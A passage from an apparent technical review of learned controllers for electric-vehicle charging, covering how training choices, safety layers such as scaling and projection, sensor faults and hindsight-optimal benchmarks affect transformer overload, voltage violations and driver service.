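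| Per day, unless stated | District, Round-Robin | District, trained | 42 kW site, Round-Robin | 42 kW site, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overload (kWh) | 3.59 | 0.0017 | 1.86 | 0.0014 |
| Share of days with overload | 77% | 0.4% | 49% | 0.6% |
| Largest single excess (kW) | 34.2 | 3.2 | 19.3 | 1.6 |
| Energy delivered (kWh) | 9,891 | 11,510 | 122.7 | 122.4 |
| Cars leaving with under 95% of expected charge | 23.9% | 6.3% | 12.5% | 9.0% |
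| Tracking error (kWh) | 3,411 | 2,494 | 100.0 | 122.2 |

In the district, the trained controller did better than Round-Robin on every measure. It delivered 16% more energy with almost no overload, so Round-Robin had left plenty of capacity unused. At the 42 kW site, the trained controller also nearly eliminated overload and served drivers somewhat better, but it followed the purchased power profile 22% less closely. Respecting the transformer limit explains little of this tracking gap, because Round-Robin kept most of its lead when a projection removed its overload.

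The remaining overload in the district seems to come from a single network. The five networks together had two overloaded intervals in 500 simulated days, and the reported averages and spreads are consistent with both occurring in the same network on different days. One interval, 3.2 kW above the limit for 15 minutes, accounts for 0.8 kWh of the roughly 0.85 kWh total overload, so the average of 0.0017 kWh a day does not describe any of the five networks well.

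### Which parts of the training mattered

To measure what each part contributed, Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues changed one at a time at the 42 kW site. These runs had only a fifth of the training and two or three networks per variant, so small differences mean little. The first table row shows the self-adjusting version under the same conditions, and the other rows use fixed prices.

| Price of overload | Price of undercharging | Energy delivered (kWh/day) | Overload (kWh/day) | Share of days with overload |
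|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted, final value 54 | Adjusted | 114.7 | 0.003 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 5 | 119.9 | 0.011 | 4.0% |
| 10 | 50 | 118.3 | 1.051 | 27.0% |
| 100 | 5 | 107.6 | 0.010 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 50 | 109.6 | 0.000 | 0.0% |
| 500 | 5 | 103.0 | 0.000 | 0.0% |
| 2,000 | 50 | 92.1 | 0.000 | 0.5% |

Well-chosen fixed penalties can work as well as adjusted ones. With fixed penalties of 10 and 5, the controller delivered more energy and tracked better than with adjusted penalties, and the difference in overload was too small to be conclusive. But raising only the second penalty to 50 led to overload on 27% of days, because undercharging a car was then penalised so heavily. In the fully trained district runs, fixed penalties of 100 and 50 gave practically the same results as adjusted ones.

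With automatic adjustment, one setting worked at both sites without a search. Fixed penalty weights are hard to carry over from one site to another, partly because the program scales the reward to the size of the site. A weight of 100 reduces the reward 15 times as much per kWh of overload at the 42 kW site as in the district.

The Round-Robin demonstrations brought no measurable benefit except when the network had to express its commands as corrections to Round-Robin's. When the researchers let the network set the power directly instead, satisfaction rose from 0.970 to 0.982 with no clear change in overload. When they also removed the demonstrations, satisfaction was still higher than with the full method.

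The demonstrations also did not make training safe. Early in training at the 42 kW site, the learner overloaded the transformer more than Round-Robin did. Round-Robin ignores the transformer's limit, so the learner can learn little from its decisions about staying within that limit, and it then tries many variations on those decisions.

The transformer's limit and current household load were much more important inputs. Without them, the network delivered only 59 kWh a day, about half as much as before, and satisfaction fell to 0.834. Overload rose from 0.003 to 0.040 kWh a day. The penalty for overload still applied, but the network could no longer determine when charging was safe, so it charged little and sometimes still charged at the wrong time.

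The margin contributed less. Without it, the controller delivered more energy and average overload was 0.015 instead of 0.003 kWh a day, though the difference in overload is too small to be conclusive with so few networks. Most of the improvement over Round-Robin therefore came from learning. Allowing an average of 0.5 kWh of overload a day also improved tracking and service, but caused overload on 5% of days.

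A controller can earn a high reward while overloading the grid. At the 42 kW site, the baseline with the highest return had learned only to follow the purchased profile. It overloaded the transformer on 68% of days, more often than charging every car at full speed did. Constrained policy optimisation, which had no reward for serving drivers, failed in the opposite way. In the district, it overloaded substations on 3.4% of days but delivered only 1,269 kWh a day, about an eighth of Round-Robin's total. Per kWh delivered, it caused about twenty times as much overload as the main controller.

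### Learning from an optimiser's examples

Demonstrations from a better controller than Round-Robin may be more useful. Liu, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Approach for Vehicle-to-Building Charging*, took theirs from an optimiser that was given all future arrivals in advance. They simulated an office building modelled on a Nissan research site with 15 chargers, some of which can also draw power from cars. During training, the program sometimes replaced the network's command with the optimiser's, and it stored both kinds of decision in the training memory.

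Here the network learns from the cost that followed the solver's decisions rather than having to copy them, so training does not directly push it to output the average of several hindsight schedules. It can still overrate a decision that worked only because the solver had data about the future.

With the solver's examples as guidance, the controller's total electricity bill for three test months was $20,472, about the same as the best simple rule's $20,486. Without them, the bill was $21,157, clearly higher than the rule's. Over all nine months, the trained controller's bill was only 0.3% below the rule's and 1% above the hindsight optimum's.

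Liu and colleagues don't test a grid limit; they assume that all chargers can run at full power without exceeding the building's capacity. The controller's only incentive to limit the load is a demand charge, which is based on the month's highest demand. This is a weak substitute for a transformer limit. After one high peak, the building can reach the same level again that month without increasing the demand charge, but the transformer heats up each time.

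The program also used fixed rules to correct the network's commands, for example by forcing a car to charge if it would otherwise miss its target. Without most of these corrections, the three-month bill rose to $21,274, so they affected the bill about as much as the solver did.

### Other ways to train with constraints

Su and colleagues distinguish limits that must hold at every moment from limits on a total or average over time. A transformer's rating is usually closer to the first kind, but fixed penalties and Lagrange multipliers work on totals or averages. The review therefore classes both as methods that encourage a controller to respect a limit but don't guarantee it.

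Constrained policy optimisation restricts how far each training update may move the controller and steers it back when the expected violation is too high. It still caused some overload in the district study with its limit set to zero, although Su and colleagues include this family among the methods that can guarantee hard limits. Like a multiplier, it controls an expected value, which the program has to estimate from simulated days.

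The review also covers methods that use Lyapunov functions or Gaussian processes. A Lyapunov function is a mathematical measure that must decrease as the system returns to a safe state, while a Gaussian process estimates how uncertain a prediction is. Neither has been used much in power systems. Finding a suitable Lyapunov function is difficult with many constraints, and Gaussian processes become slow as problems grow. Shields and safety layers instead block or change unsafe commands, and can keep doing so after training.

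Few researchers have applied these techniques to transformers. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues compare twelve earlier reinforcement-learning methods for charging. Two of them penalise transformer overload or ageing, but none treats the transformer limit as a separate constraint. Several deal with voltage instead.

### Voltage limits

Voltage is harder to learn than transformer load because it depends on where each car charges and on the load along the whole feeder. *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Electric Vehicle Charging Station Management in Distribution Network* (Fan, Liebman and Wang, 2024) compares an adjusted price with a fixed penalty on a simulated network with 20 chargers. The adjusted price resulted in 294 voltage violations and the fixed penalty in 436, at about the same energy cost. The paper reports only one fixed-penalty result, so a better penalty weight might have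 narrowed the gap.

They also show that the controller's behaviour depends on what the penalty measures. Penalising the number of violations leads to fewer but larger ones, while penalising their total size leads to many small ones. In the main comparison, the total size of the violations fell by 29% and their number by 33%, so the average violation became slightly larger.

Orfanoudakis, Oliehoek and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale EV Smart Charging*, put the grid's equations inside the training. In the standard algorithm they started from, called TD3, a second network estimates how good each command is, and the controller learns from that estimate. Their version, PI-TD3, works in the following steps:

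1. Take a stretch of recorded prices, household loads and car arrivals.
2. Let the controller choose charging commands for that stretch.
3. Calculate the resulting battery levels and the voltage at every point in the network.
4. Calculate the reward, including a penalty for voltages more than 5% from their nominal value.
5. Use calculus to work back through the equations and find how a small change in each command would change the reward.

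The controller therefore learns directly that charging less at one end of the feeder would raise the voltage there. The method worked best when the stretch covered 20 to 40 quarter-hours, and clearly worse when it covered only five steps. The second network estimates what happens after the stretch ends.

The researchers tested the method on a network with 150 chargers and so much other load that voltages often left the permitted band even without charging. The table shows averages over 50 simulated periods of about three days each. All the controllers except the full-speed and no-charging ones could feed power from the cars back into the grid.

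| Controller | Voltage violations | Driver satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed on arrival | 169.5 | 100.0% |
| TD3 | 127.8 | 90.2% |
| No charging | 106.6 | 52.1% |
| PI-TD3 | 104.2 | 95.6% |
| MPC with perfect knowledge | 98.7 | 99.9% |

PI-TD3 caused 18% fewer violations than TD3 while charging the cars more fully. It also caused slightly fewer than not charging at all, presumably because cars supplied power when the voltage was low. The number of violations varied so much between periods that the standard deviation exceeds the average for every controller in the table except charging at full speed on arrival. Most of the remaining violations were unavoidable for any controller, since one with perfect knowledge avoided only a few more.

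The controller still needs the penalty as well as the physics. Its reward has three fixed weights, for voltage, cost and undercharging, and the equations only help it estimate more accurately how to improve the total. If the operator's cable data are wrong, the controller learns to protect a feeder that differs from the real one. The controller also had more information than many public operators have, including each car's battery level and departure time.

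At larger sites, voltage violations can remain common even after training with adjusted prices. In *HetGPS*, Wang, Nimalsiri and colleagues (2026) trained a reinforcement-learning controller with a separate price for the voltage at each monitored point. They tested it on five simulated networks with 200 to 3,218 cars, which were demanding because every household had an electric car. When the controller acted on its own, between 3.9% and 7.7% of the hourly voltage readings were outside the permitted range. The researchers therefore added a filter that corrects the commands before they reach the chargers.

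## Enforcing the limit while the controller runs

Even carefully trained controllers cause some overloads. With no filter to correct them, the safest racing networks that Cao and Borrelli trained broke the track limits in 1% of runs. *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (2023), a review of networks that copy MPC, concludes that plain imitation is unsuitable for safety-critical systems because nothing guarantees that the network will stay within the limits. A separate calculation between the network and the chargers can provide that guarantee by checking every command against the headroom and lowering it when necessary. This works however the engineer trained the controller, but it depends on correct measurements and does not ensure that drivers get enough energy.

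### Blocking, scaling and projecting commands

The program can offer the network only permitted choices, which *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls action masking. Suppose the headroom is 17 kW and each charger is either off or drawing 11 kW. Once one car is charging, 6 kW remains, so the program removes "start" from the options for every other car. The block-placing game of Ghahtarani and colleagues works this way.

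If charging power is adjustable, masking can rescale the network's output to the permitted range. With four 11 kW chargers and 17 kW of headroom, an output of 0.5 would then mean 8.5 kW, half the headroom, instead of 22 kW, half the chargers' combined power.

Scaling leaves the network's output alone and shrinks the resulting commands when their total is too high:

command sent = command requested × min(1, headroom / total requested)

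headroom = max(0, (1 − margin) × limit − other load)

In the earlier example, a 42 kW transformer supplies 25 kW of household load and four cars that each request 11 kW. With no margin, headroom is 17 kW and the factor is 17/44 ≈ 0.386, so each car gets 4.25 kW. If the cars request only 12 kW in total, the factor is 1 and each car gets what it requested. If household load reaches 45 kW, headroom is zero and all charging stops, but the transformer is still 3 kW over its limit.

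Real chargers adjust power in steps, which complicates this. When a fifth car plugs in, the formula gives each car 3.4 kW, which is below the 4.2 kW minimum of a three-phase charger. Rounding down would stop all five cars and leave the 17 kW unused, while rounding up would overload the transformer by 4 kW. The program therefore needs another rule that makes one car wait.

Researchers call any such correction a projection, but in mathematics a projection is the nearest permitted point, which often differs from the scaled set of commands. Suppose two cars request 11 kW each and two request 3 kW each, with the same 17 kW of headroom. Scaling reduces these requests to 6.7 and 1.8 kW. The nearest commands, measured by the sum of squared changes, cut every request by 2.75 kW, to 8.25 and 0.25 kW. A charger can't supply 0.25 kW, so the two cars that requested 3 kW get nothing.

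Either correction also changes the network's later inputs, because cars charge more slowly than it commanded and fall behind schedule. An engineer who uses DAgger should therefore run the network with the projection in place. *Enforcing Policy Feasibility Constraints through Differentiable Projection for Energy Optimization* (2021) builds the projection into the network as a layer, so that training adjusts the weights according to the corrected commands instead of the original ones.

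### What learning adds once the limit is enforced

Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues tested scaling at their site with a 42 kW transformer and 20 chargers, using Round-Robin and three controllers they had trained by reinforcement learning for a fifth of the usual time. Scaling eliminated overload in every case. It reduced the energy delivered by 0.035% for the learned controllers and 1.9% for Round-Robin. The learned controllers lost less because they rarely exceeded the limit without it.

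| Controller at the 42 kW site | Overload (kWh/day) | Energy delivered (kWh/day) | Tracking error (kWh/day) | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-Robin | 1.86 | 122.7 | 100.0 | 0.974 |
| Round-Robin with scaling | 0 | about 120 | 102.3 | 0.971 |
| Learned, short training, no scaling | 0.003 | 114.7 | 123.6 | 0.970 |
| Learned, full training, no scaling | 0.0014 | 122.4 | 122.2 | 0.985 |

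A one-line formula therefore protected the transformer as well as a million steps of training did. The fully trained controller gave better service at this site. Cars left with 1.5% less than the expected charge on average, compared with 2.9% under scaled Round-Robin. But the trained controller followed the purchased power profile about 19% less closely, so an operator who pays heavily for deviations from that profile might reasonably choose scaled Round-Robin.

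The controllers with short training satisfied drivers about as well as scaled Round-Robin, but they delivered less energy and tracked worse. A learned controller is therefore worth the effort only if it performs well.

The case for learning is stronger in the 600-port district, where the trained controller delivered more energy than Round-Robin and tracked better. The researchers did not test scaling there, but it would hardly have narrowed these gaps. Round-Robin's overload was less than 4 kWh a day out of almost 10,000 kWh delivered, so scaling would have changed few of its commands.

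No comparable test covers a charging controller trained by imitation. The formula would protect the transformer equally well, but it could disadvantage drivers more if the copied schedules often run close to the limit.

### What the guarantee assumes

Su and colleagues warn that even a hard guarantee can fail when the real system differs from the model. In the four-car example, scaling should hold the total load at exactly 42 kW. The table shows what happens when one of the assumptions behind the scaling is wrong.

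| Fault | Power to cars | Real total load |
|---|---|---|
| The meter shows 20 kW of household load instead of 25 kW | 22 kW | 47 kW |
| Household load rises to 30 kW before the next update | 17 kW | 47 kW |
| Someone has entered the limit as 50 kW | 25 kW | 50 kW |
| One charger misses its command and stays at 11 kW | 23.75 kW | 48.75 kW |

A 5% margin absorbs errors of up to 2.1 kW. The program treats the limit as 39.9 kW and gives each car 3.7 kW, or makes one car wait if 3.7 kW is below the charger's minimum. Absorbing the 5 kW meter error in the first row would require a 12% margin. Updating more often helps with the second fault, since household load can change far more in 15 minutes than in a few seconds.

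Current limits in the charger give partial protection. The charger tells the car the maximum current it may draw and can disconnect a car that draws more. However, this enforces only the command the charger has received. The charger's built-in maximum protects its cable but not the transformer.

In *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning*, Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues (2024) tested a projection on real equipment. They built the electrical systems of four houses, each with solar panels, a home battery and controllable heaters that imitated both household load and a 7.4 kW car charger. Over 48 days, they rotated four controllers among the houses, and each controller set battery and charger power every 15 minutes. Every five seconds, a safety layer applied the projection, moving those settings to the nearest ones that should keep the house within its 9.2 kW connection limit.

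The houses still exceeded the limit, mainly because the batteries delivered less power at low charge than the model assumed. One battery stopped discharging below 10% and did not start again until it had recharged above that level. None of this was in the manufacturer's documentation. The safety layer sometimes did not act because, according to its model, the battery could still supply the house. Errors in calibrating the heaters added 150 to 200 W, and measurements from different devices arrived at slightly different times.

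The main breaker of one house also tripped. The safety layer had counted only active power, the part that does useful work, while the breaker responds to the total current. The heaters' dimmers drew a lot of extra current. Correcting the formula lowered the permitted active power from 9.2 to about 8.7 kW. Car chargers may draw less extra current than dimmers, but an engineer should check this before setting a limit in kW.

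With the same safety layer, a controller still learning by reinforcement exceeded the limit by a total of 594 Wh over the 48 days, compared with 408 Wh for simple rules and 27 Wh for a decision tree. The decision tree chose lower charging powers, so it needed the safety layer less. A controller that leaves a margin below the limit is therefore still valuable when a safety layer is in place.

### Wrong and late data

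Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues also tested their fully trained controller on bad data. They ran it at the 42 kW site without scaling and corrupted its inputs in one way at a time. The largest excess in the table is an average over the five trained networks.

| Error in the inputs | Days with overload | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 0.5 kW |
| 10% of port states swapped between charging and full | 13.4% | 8.5 kW |
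| 10% of ports shown as empty | 13.8% | 9.6 kW |
| Port data 15 minutes late | 22.6% | 7.2 kW |
| Other load 15 minutes old | 6.4% | 3.4 kW |
| Other load 20% too low | 4.4% | 1.7 kW |
| Other load 20% too high | 0.0% | 0.0 kW |
| Transformer limit 5% too high | 1.2% | 1.0 kW |

Errors in the port data did the most harm because the controller's network adjusts Round-Robin's commands only at ports where it detects a car ready to charge. A misread port therefore gets Round-Robin's original command, which doesn't account for the transformer. Even so, overload stayed below 0.17 kWh a day, less than a tenth of Round-Robin's 1.86. Overload could be higher on a real site, because Round-Robin received correct port data in these tests but would get the same wrong data there.

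Scaling should prevent the overloads caused by port errors. The researchers' formula adds up the commands for all ports, whether or not a car is connected, so it doesn't need to know which ports are in use. Scaling would not correct for errors in the other load, because the network and the formula both use the same wrong value. With scaling in place, the meter for the other load becomes the most important sensor on the site, although errors in it did less damage than port errors in the tests.

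### Falsified data and lost connections

These errors were all random or constant, but an attacker could choose the worst moment and the most damaging value. If someone falsifies the household reading in the four-car example to 5 kW, scaling allows the cars the apparent headroom of 37 kW, and the transformer carries 62 kW. A falsely high reading would instead stop charging for no reason.

Digital signatures let the controller reject messages that do not come from the real meter, but they do not help if the attacker controls the meter. In that case, the operator needs to check the readings against other data. The load measured at the transformer should roughly equal the sum of the household and charger meters, and a street that normally uses 25 kW at 19:00 is unlikely to drop to 5 kW within a minute. A careful attacker can keep false readings within the normal range, so these checks limit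 the damage but do not rule it out. A separate relay at the transformer gives stronger protection by switching off the chargers when the measured current is too high, provided the relay does not rely on the same data.

If a charger keeps following its last command after losing its connection, a car can continue charging at 11 kW from the afternoon, when demand is low, into the evening peak. Each command should therefore expire after a few minutes, and the charger should then fall back to a preset power.

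The preset that chargers use when they lose their connection must be safe when other load is highest. At the 42 kW site, other load peaked at up to 79% of the transformer's limit on the test days, or about 33 kW. This leaves 9 kW, enough for two cars at the minimum setting of a three-phase charger. The chargers cannot take turns without a connection, so the operator would have to choose two of the twenty in advance and let the others stop. This assumes that the limit has not dropped for a demand-response event. The preset must also fit any default settings that regulations require. When the connection returns, the chargers should restart after random delays so that they don't all ramp up at once.

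### Switching to a fallback controller

A supervisor is a program that can switch from the neural controller to a fallback controller when data are old or implausible, or when the projection corrects the network too often. Li and Sun's OOD-Charging makes this change gradually, by reducing the radius around an MPC's command. An abrupt switch is easier to inspect, but the supervisor should wait until conditions have been normal for a while before switching back, or the two controllers may alternate every few minutes.

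The fallback controller must also respect the limit. When a command was very far from feasible, Ruddick and colleagues put the battery in its standard mode and used the safety layer again to find the highest permitted charging power. They note that setting the charger to full power could have tripped the main breaker. Round-Robin would need scaling for the same reason.

In Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, the fallback is the network's own last safe plan. They trained networks to copy the whole sequence of actions that an MPC plans, instead of only the first one. At each step, the program does the following:

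1. Simulate the new plan and check every limit along the way.
2. If the plan is safe and costs no more than the rest of the previous plan, adopt it.
3. Otherwise, continue with the previous plan, extended by one step with a simple controller that is known to be safe.

In simulated flights of a small drone, a network without these checks stayed within the limits in 84.8% of runs. With the checks, it stayed within them in every run and needed the old plan in 8% of steps. Checking a plan takes much less computation than producing one. A decision took 0.2 milliseconds, compared with more than a second for the MPC.

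The guarantee requires a safe plan at the start and an exact model of the system. A charging site easily meets the first condition, since a plan in which no car charges adds nothing to the load. The second is harder to meet, because a new car or an unexpected rise in household load can make a plan that was safe 15 minutes ago unsafe. A version for charging would need to reserve some headroom and scale the old plan down when that runs out.

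### Voltage needs a model of the network

Scaling every car's charging power by the same factor works for a transformer limit because each kilowatt adds the same load wherever the car charges. But for a voltage limit, cutting 1 kW at the far end of a feeder helps more than cutting 1 kW next to the transformer.

The filter that Wang and colleagues added to HetGPS in August 2026 therefore uses a simplified model of the feeder. It starts from the latest measured voltages, predicts how the proposed commands will change them and looks for a small correction that brings the voltages back into the permitted band. Computing an exact correction for thousands of cars would take too long, so the filter makes ten rounds of approximate corrections. It also caps the change to each car's command. Commands run from −1 for full discharging to 1 for full charging, and the cap lies between 0.20 and 0.35, depending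 on how serious a voltage problem a learned model predicts.

Across the five networks, the share of voltage readings outside the band fell from 3.9–7.7% to 0.5–3.4%. At least 99% of cars still left within ten percentage points of their target charge. The reward, which includes energy costs and battery wear, worsened by 12–21%.

The cap explains much of why some readings were still outside the band, at least on the smallest network. In a separate test of fixed caps on that network, 3.8% of readings were outside the band with a cap of 0.2, but only 0.01% with a cap of 0.5. The larger cap made the reward about 54% worse. Using a learned model to help choose which cars to correct left 7.1% of readings outside the band with a cap of 0.3, compared with 1.6% with the feeder model alone.

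Another cause is the order of the corrections. After the voltage filter runs, a separate rule raises a car to full power if it needs at least 90% of the energy its charger can still deliver before departure, so that the car is ready to leave. If the filter has just lowered that car's power, the rule reverses the correction.

Wang and colleagues multiplied transformer capacity by four to keep it from becoming the limiting factor, so their results also provide little evidence about transformers. Their feeder model assumes equal load on all three phases, but cars that charge on a single phase can pull its voltage much lower than that of the others. Wang and colleagues think such a filter needs a tested margin for model errors before anyone can certify it.

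### When there is too little power left

Pilát's clamp raises the same problem of order at a transformer. In the earlier two-car example, the cars need 8.75 kW in the second hour, but only 8 kW is available. If the clamp acts last, the cars overload the transformer. If scaling acts last, they get 1.6 and 6.4 kW and leave 0.15 and 0.6 kWh short.

Scaling also ignores how urgently each car needs its energy. Suppose one of the four cars sharing 17 kW of headroom leaves in an hour and needs 8 kWh, while the others stay all night. Equal scaling gives it only 4.25 kWh before it leaves. A program given the departure times could charge it at 8 kW, charge two of the others at 4.5 kW each and delay the last one. Without departure times, the operator can at least give priority to cars that have received the least energy so far. If each charger has its own controller, scaling in proportion to requests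 can also give a larger share to a controller that always requests full power than to one that requests only what its car needs.

A projection that checks only the present can't prevent the two-car shortfall, because the command in the first hour is within the limit. A projection that works backwards from the end can prevent it by reserving 7 kW in the second hour for car B, and therefore raising car A's power in the first hour from 5.25 kW to the safe 6 kW.

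*Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning* (2022) automates this kind of calculation for a local grid that has to keep running if it loses its connection to the main grid. The program works backwards to find the states from which the grid could do this, then moves each command to the nearest one that keeps the grid within those states. In a simulated residential area based on real measurements, the controller never broke a constraint.

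For charging, the calculation needs an upper bound on the demand that may still arrive. Such a bound is realistic on a street where a known number of cars come home every evening. At a public site with twenty 11 kW chargers behind a 42 kW transformer, the free ports could all fill within minutes with cars that leave again in an hour. No schedule could then serve everyone, so the operator has to decide beforehand how much energy to promise each driver.

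## Measuring a controller against the optimal schedule

When a controller undercharges cars or follows its target power profile badly, it may be poorly trained, or no real-time controller could have done better that day. To try to distinguish these cases, researchers usually compare the controller with the hindsight optimum, the best schedule computed with the whole day known. The gap between the two is the most the controller could improve, but it combines losses from not knowing the future with losses from imperfect learning. The comparison is also weak evidence about rare overloads, which need separate measures and far more test days than most studies use.

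### Why no controller can beat hindsight

On any day, the hindsight optimum is the cheapest schedule that meets the constraints. A causal controller that meets the same constraints produces one of the schedules the optimum was chosen from, so it can't cost less on that day or on average. *Information Relaxations and Dynamic Zero-Sum Games* (2014) sets out the general principle that the best result achievable with extra information bounds what can be achieved without it.

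The comparison is fair only if the controller and the optimal schedule must meet the same constraints. A controller that overloads the transformer or undercharges cars is solving an easier problem, so its schedule can cost less than the hindsight optimum.

The earlier two-car example shows what makes up the gap. Car A needs 7 kWh over two hours. Car B also needs 7 kWh, but it comes only for the second hour, on half of all days. The limit is 8 kW, and the objective is to minimise the sum of the squared loads.

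| Controller | Power to car A in the first hour | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight optimum | 7 kW if car B is coming, otherwise 3.5 kW | 61.25 |
| Best causal rule within the limit | 6 kW | 68.5 |
| Poorly trained network | 7 kW | 73.5 |

The network costs 12.25 more than the hindsight optimum. No causal controller could avoid 7.25 of this, and the other 5 comes from poor training. If car B's driver always booked a day ahead and the network received the booking but didn't use it, the gap would still be 12.25. Poor training would then account for all of it, because a causal controller could use the booking to match the hindsight optimum.

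### Narrowing down the cause

At a real site, nobody knows what the best causal controller would cost, because finding it means planning for every possible sequence of arrivals. But any causal baseline that respects the constraints gives an upper limit on that cost. In the example, a rule that always starts car A at 6.4 kW costs about 70, so better training could cut the network's cost by at least 3.5.

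The hindsight optimum gives a lower limit on average cost, and researchers can raise that limit by penalising the planner for using its foresight. Suppose the penalty adds 7 points to the planner's cost for each kW it gives car A in the first hour when car B is coming, and subtracts 7 points per kW when car B is not. A causal controller gives car A the same power on both kinds of day, so these adjustments cancel out on average. The hindsight planner loses most of its advantage, and its average cost rises from 61.25 to 67.9. Better training could therefore reduce the network's average cost by at most 5.6.

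Setting a good fee requires estimating how each decision affects later costs, which is hard for a large site. The plain bound, without a fee, may be enough in some problems. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Sampled Information Relaxation Dual Bounds* (2017) describes it as simple to implement and potentially quite effective in a ride-sharing model.

A simple baseline can help separate the error due to missing information from the error due to learning. In *EV2Gym*, Orfanoudakis, Diaz-Londono and colleagues (2024) tested controllers on a simulated public site with 20 chargers, where the aim was to follow a purchased power profile. The squared tracking error averaged 600 for the hindsight optimum and 17,400 for the best of six controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Round-Robin, the baseline here, also ran without information about future arrivals, and its error averaged 4,200. Missing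 information therefore explains at most 3,600 of the 16,800 gap between the best trained controller and the optimum, and the rest comes from learning.

An MPC with the network's inputs and a realistic forecast is usually a more demanding baseline. In *Adaptive Charging Networks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2020) simulated the Caltech garage's MPC on sessions from September 2018. The MPC used each connected car's departure time and energy need, but no information about future arrivals. With idealised chargers and batteries, it came within 0.4% of the hindsight optimum on energy delivered and did up to 14.1% better than Earliest Deadline First. If a neural controller with the same inputs delivered 5% less energy than the optimum in that simulation, its training would account for nearly all of the shortfall.

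Re-optimising at each arrival can be a much weaker baseline than the optimal schedule, though the two sound similar. The version that Ghahtarani and colleagues tested ignored future arrivals and barely beat the simplest rules, while a tuned threshold rule came much closer to the performance of their network trained with DAgger. Comparing the network only with re-optimisation would have made learning look far more valuable than it was.

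### When the benchmark is inexact

The hindsight optimum comes from a model of the site, and that model may leave out details that affect real charging. For example, a battery charges more slowly when nearly full. In EV2Gym, this slowdown begins at a set battery level. If that level is 80%, a 60 kWh battery that is 80% full and offered 11 kW takes in only 7.2 kWh over the next hour.

Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues left the slowdown out of their optimiser, then ran its schedules in EV2Gym, which models the slowdown. The squared tracking error was 6.6% higher than the optimiser had calculated at the 42 kW site and 57% higher in the 600-port district. The calculated error is still a valid lower bound, because ignoring a restriction cannot make the optimum worse, but it may be impossible to achieve. The simulated error is achievable, but an optimiser that allowed for the slowdown might reduce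 it.

Some Caltech chargers can be set only to 0, 8, 16, 24 or 32 amperes. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, such steps greatly reduced the energy that MPC delivered at crowded sites, while realistic batteries had a relatively small effect. If the hindsight optimum can use any current but the controller can't, the gap between them also includes the effect of the charger's limits.

A solver may run out of time on an integer program before it finds the best schedule. Researchers can then use the proven limit on the optimum that most solvers report, because the best schedule found so far is not a bound on how well a controller can do.

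### A year with thirteen home batteries

*Comparison of machine learning and MPC methods for control of home battery storage systems* (Mueller, de Jongh and colleagues, 2025) provides the data needed to separate forecast errors from copying errors, though for home batteries rather than cars. The researchers simulated 13 German households with solar panels and batteries on a shared 160 kVA transformer for 34,848 quarter-hours, almost a year. They scaled up household load and solar generation so that the grid would exceed its limits without batteries.

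The goal was to minimise the squared power that each house exchanged with the grid, summed over all houses and intervals. The simple rule stored surplus solar power and discharged the battery when the house needed more than its panels supplied. The three versions of MPC planned 24 hours ahead. One planned for each house separately and ignored the grid, another used simplified grid equations, and the third used the full equations. Each version ran once with perfect forecasts and once with a naive forecast that repeated the past 24 hours.

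The researchers trained two networks to copy the decisions that the full-grid MPC had made with perfect forecasts in the previous year. One was an ordinary network, which took 8 minutes to train. The other was a graph network, which also received the layout of the grid and took 38 minutes. The researchers also tried six reinforcement-learning methods, but most were not competitive. The table includes the two they kept: augmented random search (ARS), which used only current measurements, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

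| Controller | Forecast | Objective (MWh²) | Transformer violations | Voltage violations | Line violations | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No batteries | – | 23.15 | 1,553 | 10 | 16 | – |
| Simple rule | – | 15.48 | 1,106 | 10 | 10 | 0.06 ms |
| MPC, each house separately | Naive | 12.10 | 375 | 4 | 6 | 0.71 s |
| MPC, each house separately | Perfect | 7.55 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 s |
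| MPC, simplified grid | Naive | 12.11 | 292 | 4 | 6 | 2.42 s |
| MPC, simplified grid | Perfect | 7.55 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 2.20 s |
| MPC, full grid | Naive | 12.11 | 273 | 2 | 4 | 5.12 s |
| MPC, full grid | Perfect | 7.55 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.66 s |
| Copy, ordinary network | Naive | 12.04 | 420 | 6 | 5 | 0.9 ms |
| Copy, ordinary network | Perfect | 8.60 | 36 | 2 | 0 | 0.9 ms |
| Copy, graph network | Naive | 12.05 | 412 | 4 | 7 | 3.1 ms |
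| Copy, graph network | Perfect | 7.96 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.1 ms |
| Reinforcement learning, ARS | – | 14.54 | 902 | 10 | 10 | 0.2 ms |
| Reinforcement learning, PPO | Naive | 15.55 | 1,097 | 10 | 5 | 142 ms |
| Reinforcement learning, PPO | Perfect | 14.80 | 1,093 | 8 | 2 | 142 ms |

With perfect forecasts, the networks and the MPC have the same information about the future, so the difference between them is the loss from imperfect copying. This loss is 1.05 for the ordinary network and 0.41 for the graph network. The naive forecast causes a larger loss of 4.56 for the full-grid MPC. A better forecast would reduce that figure, so it overstates the loss from lacking information that nobody could have had.

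With naive forecasts, both networks score slightly better than the MPC on the objective, so almost all of their gap to 7.55 seems to come from the forecast. But the networks overload the transformer in 420 and 412 quarter-hours, about 50% more often than the full-grid MPC, which overloads it in 273. This is probably because the MPC checks the grid limits every time it plans, while the networks only imitate decisions that met those limits when they were made.

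Mueller and colleagues consider imitation the best compromise for practical use, mainly because it is fast. But on this small grid, even the slowest MPC needed only about five seconds of each 15-minute interval, so an operator of a similar grid would have little reason to accept imitation's extra overloads in return for speed. On a much larger grid, MPC might not finish in time.

These results come from a single grid and don't show how much a network would vary between training runs. The test also used a home battery, which is always connected and has no departure deadline. Uncertain car arrivals, which the test doesn't include, could make the split between forecast and copying errors quite different at a charging site.

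### What to measure besides the average

The three versions of MPC show why a good average is weak evidence of safety. With perfect forecasts, all three reach 7.55, but their transformer violations range from 0 to 11. Eleven quarter-hours out of 34,848 barely affect a yearly total, even if they are the only ones that concern the grid operator.

A count of violations is also incomplete, because it treats 161 kVA and 200 kVA on a 160 kVA transformer alike. A test report should therefore include:

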